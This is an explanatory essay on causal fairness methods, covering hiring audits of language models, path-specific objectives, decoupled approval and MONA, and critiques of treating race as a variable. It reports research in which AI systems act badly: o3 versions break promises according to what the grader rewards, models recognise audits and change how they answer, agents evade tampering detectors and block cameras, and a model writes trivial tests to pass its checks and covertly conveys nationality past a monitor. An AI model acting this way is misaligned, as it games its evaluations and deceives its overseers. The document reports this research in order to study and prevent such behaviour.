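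### When hiding gender makes things worse

Even when a designer wants to change the inputs, giving the system less information can be the wrong change. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) study disparities that a predictor adds to those already in its training data. Their measure, introduced total variation, is the absolute gap between two groups' average predictions minus the absolute gap between the groups' average real outcomes.

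A predictor can widen a gap between groups by rounding. Suppose 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants studied maths, and the rest studied statistics. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by 1.2 percentage points. A system that must predict "pass" or "fail", and loses a point for each mistake, will predict that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 percentage points. If the system minimises squared error instead, it predicts 51% for mathematicians and 49% for statisticians, and the gap between men and women stays at 1.2 points.

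Their music example shows that squared error isn't always enough. Half the men and half the women on a course have high musical aptitude. In the final test, 95% of students with high aptitude pass and 5% of the others do, so men and women pass equally often. The system predicts the final result from an earlier, biased test. All the men with high aptitude pass the earlier test, but only 90% of the women with high aptitude do. Among students with low aptitude, 5% of each sex pass it.

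Bayes' rule gives the best predictions with and without gender as an input:

| | Gender hidden | Gender included |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who passed the first test | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Man who passed the first test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Woman who failed the first test | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Man who failed the first test | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Average for women | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Average for men | 0.52 | 0.50 |

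(The paper lists 0.01 for men who failed, but its pass rates imply 0.05, and the averages match only with that figure.)

With gender hidden, the system introduces a gap of 0.04 that isn't in the final results at all. With gender included, it can allow for the fact that a failed first test means less when the student is a woman, and the gap disappears. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this works for any loss function under which the best prediction is the expected outcome, such as squared error. The proof takes one line. If the features X include everything the system sees apart from the attribute A, its average prediction for group a is

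E[ E[Y | X, A = a] | A = a ] = E[Y | A = a],

which is the group's real average.

The guarantee covers groups, not individuals. Women who passed the first test get slightly lower predictions when the system knows their gender, and Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that able women among them may think this unfair. The guarantee also fails if the university admits everyone with a prediction above 0.5, because it would then admit exactly the students who passed the first test, 52.5% of the men and 47.5% of the women. Admitting each student with a probability equal to their prediction would keep the two groups' admission rates equal.

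Everitt and colleagues' criterion doesn't reflect this improvement. Gender influences the first test, which is useful, so gender has a response incentive in both versions. To remove that incentive, their method would hide the first test as well. The system would then predict 0.5 for everyone, which is fair to both groups but doesn't help find musicians.

Adding gender fixes the music test because the final results are fair and only an input is biased. Ashurst and colleagues' degree example has the bias in the outcome. Human reviewers score applicants who have degrees in either maths or statistics. Both degrees are worth 5 points, but the reviewers add a point for men and take one away for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. A system that sees only the degree learns to predict the average score for each one:

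- maths: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6
- statistics: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

The path from gender through degree to the prediction puts women at a disadvantage, even though a degree is a reasonable thing to judge an applicant on. The reviewers value the degrees equally, so the path has no effect on their scores. But the system has learned to mark down statistics because women study it. Its predictions differ by 1.2 between degrees, and the proportions of men and women who study maths differ by 0.6, so the path has an effect of 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 against women.

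The overall gap meanwhile falls from 2 points to 0.72, so anyone who measured only that gap would report an improvement. Path-specific methods can miss the problem too. Ashurst and colleagues warn that suppressing the effect of an unfair path may transfer that effect to a path the designer has labelled fair.

Including gender fixed the music test, but it would do harm here. The system would predict 6 for men and 4 for women, reproducing all of the reviewers' bias. It is better to include gender during training and then give each applicant the average of the predictions for a man and a woman with the same degree. Everyone then gets 5. But in the music test, the same procedure gives men and women with the same first result the same prediction, which brings back the gap of 0.04. So no general rule about including or hiding gender can be right. The designer has to know whether the bias is in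 the inputs or in the outcomes, and can't tell which from the predictor's accuracy.

These examples are not rare, at least among random models. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 models that met their graphical conditions for each type of loss. The best predictor introduced a gap of more than 0.01 in 20% of them when it had to make all-or-nothing predictions, and in 16% when the best prediction was the expected outcome.

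### Swapping names

The traditional way to test a particular employer or model is to change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changes. This shows what the employer or model does, which a theorem about optimal policies doesn't. In the best-known version, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés and found that distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts that difference in callback rates at about 3.2 percentage points.

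Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on 14 language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for real American job postings, identical within each pair except for the name, and asked each model whether to call the applicant. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favoured men.

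Gao and colleagues could compare a language model's two answers about a single profile under different names. Studies of people have to compare averages, because a recruiter can't judge the same application afresh under a second name. The average gap understates how often the answers differed. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the gap of 3.01 points, gave different answers to the two names in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, and the White name got the callback in roughly 1,460 of those. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, because one White name might also do better than another. Comparing names within each race would show how many.

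The latest models are harder to test in this way. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five of them applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. But when the models compared applications that were identical except for the names, they tied them every time, and in 89% of cases described the request in their own words as a test of fairness or bias. They also tied every set in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. A tie therefore doesn't show whether a model has a hidden preference about race.

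The more informative version mixed applicants of different quality so that no single request looked like an audit. When asked directly what these requests were for, the models labeled only 2% of them as fairness tests. For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places against Black applicants in a ranking of four. The tests for loans and medical care were less precise. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any effect of race they measured.

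Swapping the name on a résumé is an intervention that leaves everything else the same, so it measures only influence that travels through the name, not through education or experience. An employer could pass this test and still reject most applicants from one group because of where they went to school, as the grade predictor would.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to measure the other paths. They used American population surveys to generate 60,800 résumés in which race, gender, education, experience, names and addresses are related roughly as they are in real life. They then split the indirect effect of a protected attribute on a model's score into a part that runs through education and experience, which employment law may permit, and a part that runs through name and address, which it may forbid. These two sets of mediators can influence each other, so the size of each part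 depends on which set is changed first, and they average over both orders. They report five patterns of discrimination across eight models that overall gaps miss. An overall gap can miss effects that cancel each other, as the two uses of race did in the corrected insurance formula.

Changing more than the name brings the experiment closer to real applications but makes the result harder to interpret. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". Five models, each prompted to act both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert, all estimated higher average salaries for the men, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

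To separate the causes, Keita and colleagues varied the identity details and the descriptions independently on 300 résumés, using four of the models. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in four, where they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. Whether the rest is discrimination depends on whether "decisive" is a qualification or a word that people use more readily about men.

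### Swapping beliefs about the grader

In a comparable experiment, AI safety researchers change what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether models do what their developers intend or what they think will score well. The two usually coincide, so ordinary behaviour doesn't show which one a model is pursuing.

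The researchers made two copies of a model. They trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership wants the opposite. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI system acting on it. The measure is the difference between the two copies' behaviour:

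The difference is the rate of f when the grader wants f and the leadership doesn't, minus the rate of f when the leadership wants f and the grader doesn't.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 points to 78 during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

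Exchanging both preferences makes it possible to tell whether a model is following the grader or trying to please the user. When Højmark and colleagues changed only one party's wishes in early trials, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please the user. Name swaps don't isolate race in this way, because a name can also suggest class or nationality.

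The test is also harder for a model to recognise when the information comes from training documents instead of the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 in the prompt that the grader and the user wanted different things, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. Vohra and Ravikiran hid their audit among applicants of varying quality for much the same reason.

This experiment tests a path into the decision, from the model's belief about the grader to its action, even though the worry behind it is about rewards. The test has the same form as a name swap. Neither the promise nor the editing tool gave the model any influence over how the grader worked, so the result isn't evidence of tampering. It shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. A model like that has a motive to tamper if it gets the chance, but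 it might just as well earn its reward by obeying the grader. Højmark and colleagues' measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

To test a path out of a decision, an experimenter has to change what the decision leads to. Africa and Ting did this by counting a model's grade for its own work as its reward in one condition but not in the other. Because they changed the consequences during training, their comparison gives evidence about the incentive's effect. A name swap or a belief swap on a finished model shows only that this one policy responds to the swap.

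Højmark and colleagues provide partial evidence about the incentive by comparing models at different stages of training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where cheating was rewarded. In gpt-oss-120b, swapping the preferences shifted a simple choice of coding style towards the grader's preference by 86 points, compared with 33 before that training. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run. The models also didn't always recall the invented beliefs while working on a task, so a small shift in another model could mean either that it doesn't follow its grader or that the documents hadn't instilled the beliefs.

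Højmark and colleagues note that the method isn't limited to rewards. It could also help answer a question that the hiring audits leave open. Gao and colleagues suspect that training after GPT-3.5 moved models away from favouring White names. That training might have taught a model to disregard names, or it might have taught it only that graders dislike bias. Exchanging the model's beliefs about what graders and employers want, and then repeating the name swap, would help show which.

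## Training an agent to ignore a forbidden path

The frozen user model and current-reward-function optimisation both score an action as if it had not changed one part of the world. Farquhar and colleagues turn this idea into a general training method, the path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through a chosen part of the world.

They call that part the delicate state. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate influence can easily harm it. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to specify which beliefs its users should have. A reward can also be hard to specify for other reasons. An agent that rewrites its reward program may also remove the penalty for rewriting it. Deliberately moving a share price may be illegal. Designers may also decide that the agent should not concern itself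 with something, much as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

### Computing the score

The method has five steps:

1. Divide the world into the delicate state Z and everything else.
2. Choose a baseline, such as a default action ā.
3. Predict how Z would develop if the agent took the default action.
4. For each action a that the agent is considering, predict how everything else would develop, and add up the rewards as if Z had taken its baseline values.
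5. Choose the action with the highest total.

If U is the total reward, an ordinary agent maximises E[U(a, Z(a))], while this agent maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))].

Pearl's path-specific effect also subtracts the expected reward under ā, but this term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. To look more than one step ahead, the agent must also assume a policy for its later decisions. Z(ā) doesn't depend on a, so no path runs from the action through Z to the score, and the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

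Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the shorter route, beside a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Reward 0, the person falls in | Nothing happens |

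An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific objective holds the person's position fixed, so barging never opens the short way in the agent's calculations. The agent then expects a reward of at most 1 and takes the long way.

A penalty of 11 for barging would also have worked, since barging and then taking the short way would be worth −1. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this is the obvious solution here. They intend their method for cases where nobody can specify the penalty.

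The agent still responds to where the person actually is, so if he falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, and so sometimes barges by mistake. It earns 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty of 11 for each accidental barge.

However, the table includes no penalty for delay, so barging first and then taking the long way also scores 1. An agent that broke the tie that way would find the person in the river and take the short way after all. A small penalty for each step would solve the problem in this example, but not in every case, as the choice of baseline shows.

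### Three baselines

Farquhar and colleagues prefer a policy baseline, which simulates how the delicate state would develop if a trusted default policy chose the actions. This requires a good simulation of the whole system, while a state baseline requires only a rule for how the delicate state usually changes. A fixed baseline keeps the delicate state as it was at the start, which is reasonable if the designers can record that state and don't expect it to change much.

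Suppose that 30% of the time, people on the path move aside before the next time step, which opens the short route just as pushing them into the river would. A fixed baseline leaves this out, so the agent takes the long route, which is worth 1. A state baseline includes it, so waiting one step and then taking the best route is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. If people move aside more readily for a robot that waits politely, only a policy baseline would account for that.

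But barging also scores 3.7, because it uses up a step and the calculation keeps the person's chance of moving at 30%. A penalty for delay can't break this tie, since both actions take equally long. The objective therefore removes the agent's incentive to barge but doesn't discourage barging.

The baseline must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. The default policy must also be one the designers trust. In the two-day recommender example, a default of showing the polarising post would raise tomorrow's predicted clicks to 0.8 whatever the system did today. The neutral post would still score higher, 1.3 to 1.2, but only because tomorrow's clicks in that example don't depend on what the system shows. If hardened users preferred polarising posts, the system would plan for hardened users and choose posts to suit them.

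### Older methods in the same form

Several earlier proposals are versions of this method. The frozen user model and current-reward-function optimisation use fixed baselines. Everitt and colleagues proposed counterfactual reward functions, which use a policy baseline by scoring the agent with the reward function that the designers would have arrived at if the agent had followed a default policy.

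In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a fixed baseline keeps the faulty reward program, under which delivering both rocks is worth 2. If the default policy is to walk past the user, who corrects the program, a policy baseline uses the corrected version even when the agent takes another route. Delivering both rocks is then worth −2 and delivering the diamond is worth 1, so the agent delivers the diamond and gains nothing by avoiding the user. But somebody has to predict the correction, and in a case this simple, anyone who could predict it could correct the program directly.

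Decoupled approval avoids that prediction. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent choose two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's approval of the action it asked about.

Suppose the supervisor's honest approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and that tampering adds 5 to whatever score arrives in that step. An agent that receives feedback on the action it takes gets 1 for working and 5 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, if the agent tampers half the time, the feedback averages 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 for working and 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 for tampering. Tampering raises both averages by 2.5, so the agent learns to work.

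This depends on the tampering affecting all questions equally. If it added 5 only when the agent asked about tampering, the averages would be 1 and 2.5, and the agent would learn to tamper again. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption break their assumption.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. These are the results for the version based on policy gradients, a standard way of adjusting a policy towards actions that score well, and for the methods they compared it with:

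| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, which the agent maximises one step at a time, so it has no reason to create opportunities for later tampering. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that couldn't gain from tampering. In a version based on Q-learning, it reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time. The supervisor in these experiments, a network trained on uncorrupted rewards, was much better than most real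 supervisors.

Farquhar and colleagues classify decoupled approval as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own. It fits this category loosely, because they say the usual proofs that training converges require a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's current policy, and this one does. Uesato and colleagues had to prove convergence separately, for the Q-learning version and under their assumption about corruption.

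### Where fair policy learning matches

Nabi and colleagues' method for fair policies also removes effects along chosen paths. Set side by side, the two methods share a beginning but not an end:

| Step | Path-specific objective | Fair policy learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the forbidden paths | From the action through the delicate state to the reward | From race to the decision or outcome, except through accepted mediators |
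| Choose a comparison | A default action or policy | A different value of race |
| Work out the counterfactual | Simulate the delicate state under the default | Estimate the effect from past data |
| Remove the effect | Compute the reward with the simulated state | Adjust the model of the data until the effect is close to zero |
| Decide in a new case | Respond to the actual delicate state | Disregard the person's actual race and mediators |

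The last row matters most. The ice cream agent may use the person's real position when that is available, because the objective only removes the credit for changing it. Nabi and colleagues want to remove race's influence on the decision itself, so their policy averages over the person's race and mediators or replaces them with values drawn from the adjusted model. After training, race should no longer influence a fair policy's decisions along the forbidden paths, but a recommender trained with a path-specific objective may still change its users' opinions.

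Ignoring the forbidden path lowers the quantity that each method maximises. In a simulation with 5,000 cases, Nabi and colleagues' constraints reduced the expected outcome from 7.22 to 6.10 with one learning method and from 7.62 to 6.27 with another. Both fair policies still did better than the decisions in the original data, which averaged 4.82. The ice cream agent's reward fell from 10 to 1, although that reward did not include the harm to the person in the river.

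### Preferences that drift anyway

Farquhar and colleagues also tried their method on a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in the topics it shows them, and those who click visit more often. A population of neural networks learns to predict what users will click on. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst ones. This selection creates the incentive to change users, because networks do better if their users have become more predictable.

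The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence loyalty, since a service may reasonably earn loyalty by being good. They then recalculated the selection score as if preferences had followed a baseline. The fixed baseline used the users' original preferences, and the policy baseline used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

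Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy fell very little, loyalty changed as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted. They do so even under completely random recommendations, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing users the same favourite topics, so it speeds up the drift whether or not it has an incentive to.

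Krueger and colleagues had proposed moving the networks between groups of users, so that a network wouldn't benefit from users it had influenced. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, this initially slowed both learning and preference drift. Later it made the recommendations more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

These results expose an assumption that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A state is stable if influence that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They also compare it to software that makes users type "delete" before it erases their files, which protects against accidents but not against a malicious user. A path-specific objective is meant for systems with that kind of protection, where it is enough to remove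 the agent's incentive to influence the state.

It is an open question whether political beliefs are stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that they might be, because people already live among influences that pull in many directions. But they also imagine a user for whom the most interesting articles are radicalising ones. A recommender with no incentive to change his politics would still radicalise him by showing him the articles that interest him most. One example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the earlier methods, including the frozen user model, also assume stability without acknowledging it.

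### Effects that no experiment can measure

The objective also relies on a counterfactual that can be impossible to check. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out exactly when experiments can determine the effect of X on Y along a chosen set of paths. Assuming no hidden common causes, they can't if there is some variable R such that:

- a chosen path leads from X to R,
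- a chosen path leads on from R to Y, and
- another path from R to Y is excluded.

Avin and colleagues call R a recanting witness because it has to take one value along one path and a different value along the other.

Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In the model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. A researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, but only the direct effect should be counted. The answer therefore depends on whether the same patient would have pneumonia both with AZT and without it, which can't be observed. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

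Two imaginary populations, adapted from the counterexample in Avin and colleagues' proof, show why more data won't help. Each consists of three equal groups. Anyone with pneumonia gets antibiotics and survives, but would die without them. For simplicity, AZT has no other effect on survival.

| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | Pneumonia only without AZT | Pneumonia only with AZT | Pneumonia only with AZT |
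| Population 2 | Pneumonia either way | Pneumonia only with AZT | Never pneumonia |

In both populations, a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. Every possible trial gives the same results in both. But if everybody took AZT and received only the antibiotics they would have had without AZT, one third would survive in population 1 and two thirds in population 2.

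Changing the definition of mediation doesn't fully avoid this problem. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that avoids nested counterfactuals and is limited to questions that a future randomised trial could answer. The theory stays closely tied to the older one except where there is a recanting witness.

In fairness research, the problem affects some of the most useful distinctions. The college admissions committee wanted to forbid the direct path from educational opportunity to the test score, which may reflect coaching, and allow the path through preparation. That makes opportunity a recanting witness, so in general no experiment can separately measure the effect of coaching in this way. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception, but the simulated college's model isn't linear because it multiplies opportunity by preparation. Nabi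 and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the paths at race. They allow any path that starts with an accepted mediator, so no later variable needs one value for an allowed path and another for a forbidden one.

AI agents that act over several steps nearly always run into the recanting witness problem. Suppose a post makes a user more likely to come back tomorrow. His return brings more clicks, which is allowed, but it also exposes him to more posts that change his opinions, which isn't. His return is then a recanting witness. A designer can simulate the same user twice with the same random numbers. But two simulators could match every experiment on real users and still give different scores, just as the two populations have the same results in every trial.

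The consequences of a mistake differ between the fields. If a recommender's designers predict badly how opinions would have developed, the system gets worse at choosing posts, but it still can't gain by changing opinions as long as the prediction doesn't depend on the post being scored. If a college misestimates the effect of coaching, its policy may continue to discriminate along the path the college meant to close. Reward tampering is the easiest case when the scoring process is software, because its owner can copy the program and actually run it under both conditions.

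### Rewarding one step at a time

Path-specific objectives require somebody to say in advance which part of the world is delicate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead remove the agent's incentives over everything that happens after its current step. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent adds up rewards over a whole episode, so it can gain by setting up a trick now and exploiting it later. A MONA agent chooses each action to maximise only

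immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. The ice cream agent, for example, would barge only if the overseer thought barging was a good idea.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use Everitt and colleagues' graphical criterion to prove that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward. The agent does have such an incentive on the approval of its current action, so it could still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step.

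They compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the code. An AI judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem, and the model earned reward when its code passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, according to a separate set of thorough tests.

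Another task tested an AI safety method on discrimination. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it after seeing only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

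The ordinarily trained model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality covertly through the tone of its summary. For two teachers with the same finances, it mentioned the Welsh teacher's stable job and relatively small loan, but wrote that the English teacher had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality.

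In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still concealed it, so the hiding wasn't a response to the penalty. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

MONA, a method for controlling an agent's incentives, also stopped a kind of discrimination. It worked because the discrimination took two steps. Nationality could affect the decision only if the model's summary conveyed it, and MONA did not reward the model for the summary's effect on the later decision. If the model had seen the nationality and made the decision in a single step, using nationality would have raised the immediate reward, and MONA would not have prevented it.

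In the third task, an agent on a small grid earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block its view with one box and then push both in. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more often it learned to block the camera. In the researchers' released data for a neural network version, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

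### The cost of approval

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on the actual outcome. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and used that decision as approval for the summary. The model soon learned to sway the frozen copy with the tone of its writing, and nationality influenced the decisions again. Freezing the later decision-maker doesn't help if it still reads what the agent wrote. This is the same mistake as choosing a baseline that depends on the action.

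Approval based on the overseer's predictions is safer, but it limits the agent to strategies whose value the overseer can see. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced the move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They prove that MONA loses nothing if the overseer has perfect foresight, so how much it loses depends on how far the overseer falls short of that. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring would be enough, and proposed it for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

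They also don't guarantee that a MONA agent will never cheat over several steps. It might take the first step of a trick because that step happens to earn an immediate reward, or it might already tend to cheat because of earlier training.

In practice, the hard part is likely to be producing the approval signal. The grid's MONA agent learned from approval computed from a policy that already behaved as intended, and real designers won't have such a policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) instead computed approval with simple statistical models trained to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

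Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one. Agents that usually fail at the task have little opportunity to cheat, so their not cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

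## Whether race, preferences and rewards can be treated as separate variables

Every path-specific effect depends on modularity, the assumption that the rule for one variable can change while the rules for all the others stay the same. The direct effect of −0.05 in the admissions example comes from treating an applicant as a woman while leaving her in the department she would have chosen as a man. This makes sense only if being a woman and choosing a department are separate variables. If one is partly made up of the other, there is no causal path between them to forbid.

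### When an effect is part of the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that modularity fails for sex and race. They begin with religion, where the problem is easier to see. Suppose a diagram has one arrow from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and another to believing in papal infallibility. If the diagram is modular, every Catholic could attend a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. That is absurd, because Mass and the Pope's role are part of what Catholicism is.

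Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this kind of relation constitutive. A cause and its effect exist independently, and the cause comes first, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. The hydrogen atoms in a water molecule are part of it, not causes of its being water. Removing one leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different causal properties.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex as a social status works the same way. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate the subject with men. The usual diagram shows these patterns as effects of sex, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider them part of what sex is in our society, where "math is a male-y thing".

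Their strongest argument compares sex with having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and unkind. But this isn't the same kind of wrong as rejecting women, because attached earlobes have no wider social meaning. If teachers also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the rejections would start to look like discrimination. The indirect effects of sex therefore help explain why its direct effect is discriminatory. A researcher who removes the indirect effects to isolate the direct one may be imagining a world in which sex has little more social meaning than attached earlobes.

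This objection is stronger against some counterfactuals than others. If all women began applying to the departments that men choose, the social meaning of being a woman might well change. But a researcher can also treat the natural direct effect as an average over applicants considered one at a time, and moving one woman to another department doesn't change that meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from the pattern, like a Catholic who hasn't been to Mass since she was six, but reply that researchers study individuals only to learn about the category. That may be true, but an applicant who sues a university wants to know about her own case.

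They have a stronger case when they ask why such counterfactuals should decide whether a real practice discriminates. Suppose a department would admit 30% of men and 20% of women, but only women apply. The natural direct effect, with men as the baseline, is calculated as if women applied to the departments that men choose, so it gives this department's penalty no weight. Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, raises the related question of whether discrimination is linked to a path or to a path-specific effect. In this example, the direct path exists, but its measured effect could be zero.

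Even for a single applicant, someone has to decide which of her features should change along with her sex. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that experiments on discrimination go wrong by reducing race to its outward signs. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy put on white make-up to see how New Yorkers would treat him as a white man. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a status created by slavery, segregation and immigration law, and that a sign such as skin colour matters only because of that history. Her objection would apply even if the signs were easy to change.

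### Signals of race

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that audit studies, which send employers matched applications, change a signal of race and don't need to change anyone's race. Let C be the category and S the signal. The experimenter changes S from the value that normally accompanies c to the one that normally accompanies c′, without changing C.

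The test works only if employers infer race from the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore consulted birth certificates and surveyed people before choosing the names for their fictitious résumés. They left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents didn't recognise these disproportionately Black names as Black.

Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery. People value authenticity by social convention, yet being authentic is still different from having a certificate. Race can likewise be a status that a society has created and still be distinct from the names and faces by which people recognise it. Researchers don't always have to alter these signals of race to study their effect. One study compared traffic stops by day and by night, on the assumption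 that the police couldn't see a driver's race in the dark.

The method fails when there is no clear limit to the signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. But people judge a man's smile differently from a woman's, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less, and changed his jokes, clothes and tone of voice too. Once the experimenter has changed all of these, the play shows only how audiences treat male politicians in general. Weinberger accepts that in such cases the claim that Clinton's gender affected how people treated her, though plausible, has no precise causal meaning.

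The experiment depends on a moral judgement even when a name is the only signal that changes. An applicant's qualifications also carry information about race, since race affects access to education. The experimenter holds them constant on the assumption that an employer may fairly consider them. Weinberger also admits that his method assumes a distinction between race and social class that it does not provide.

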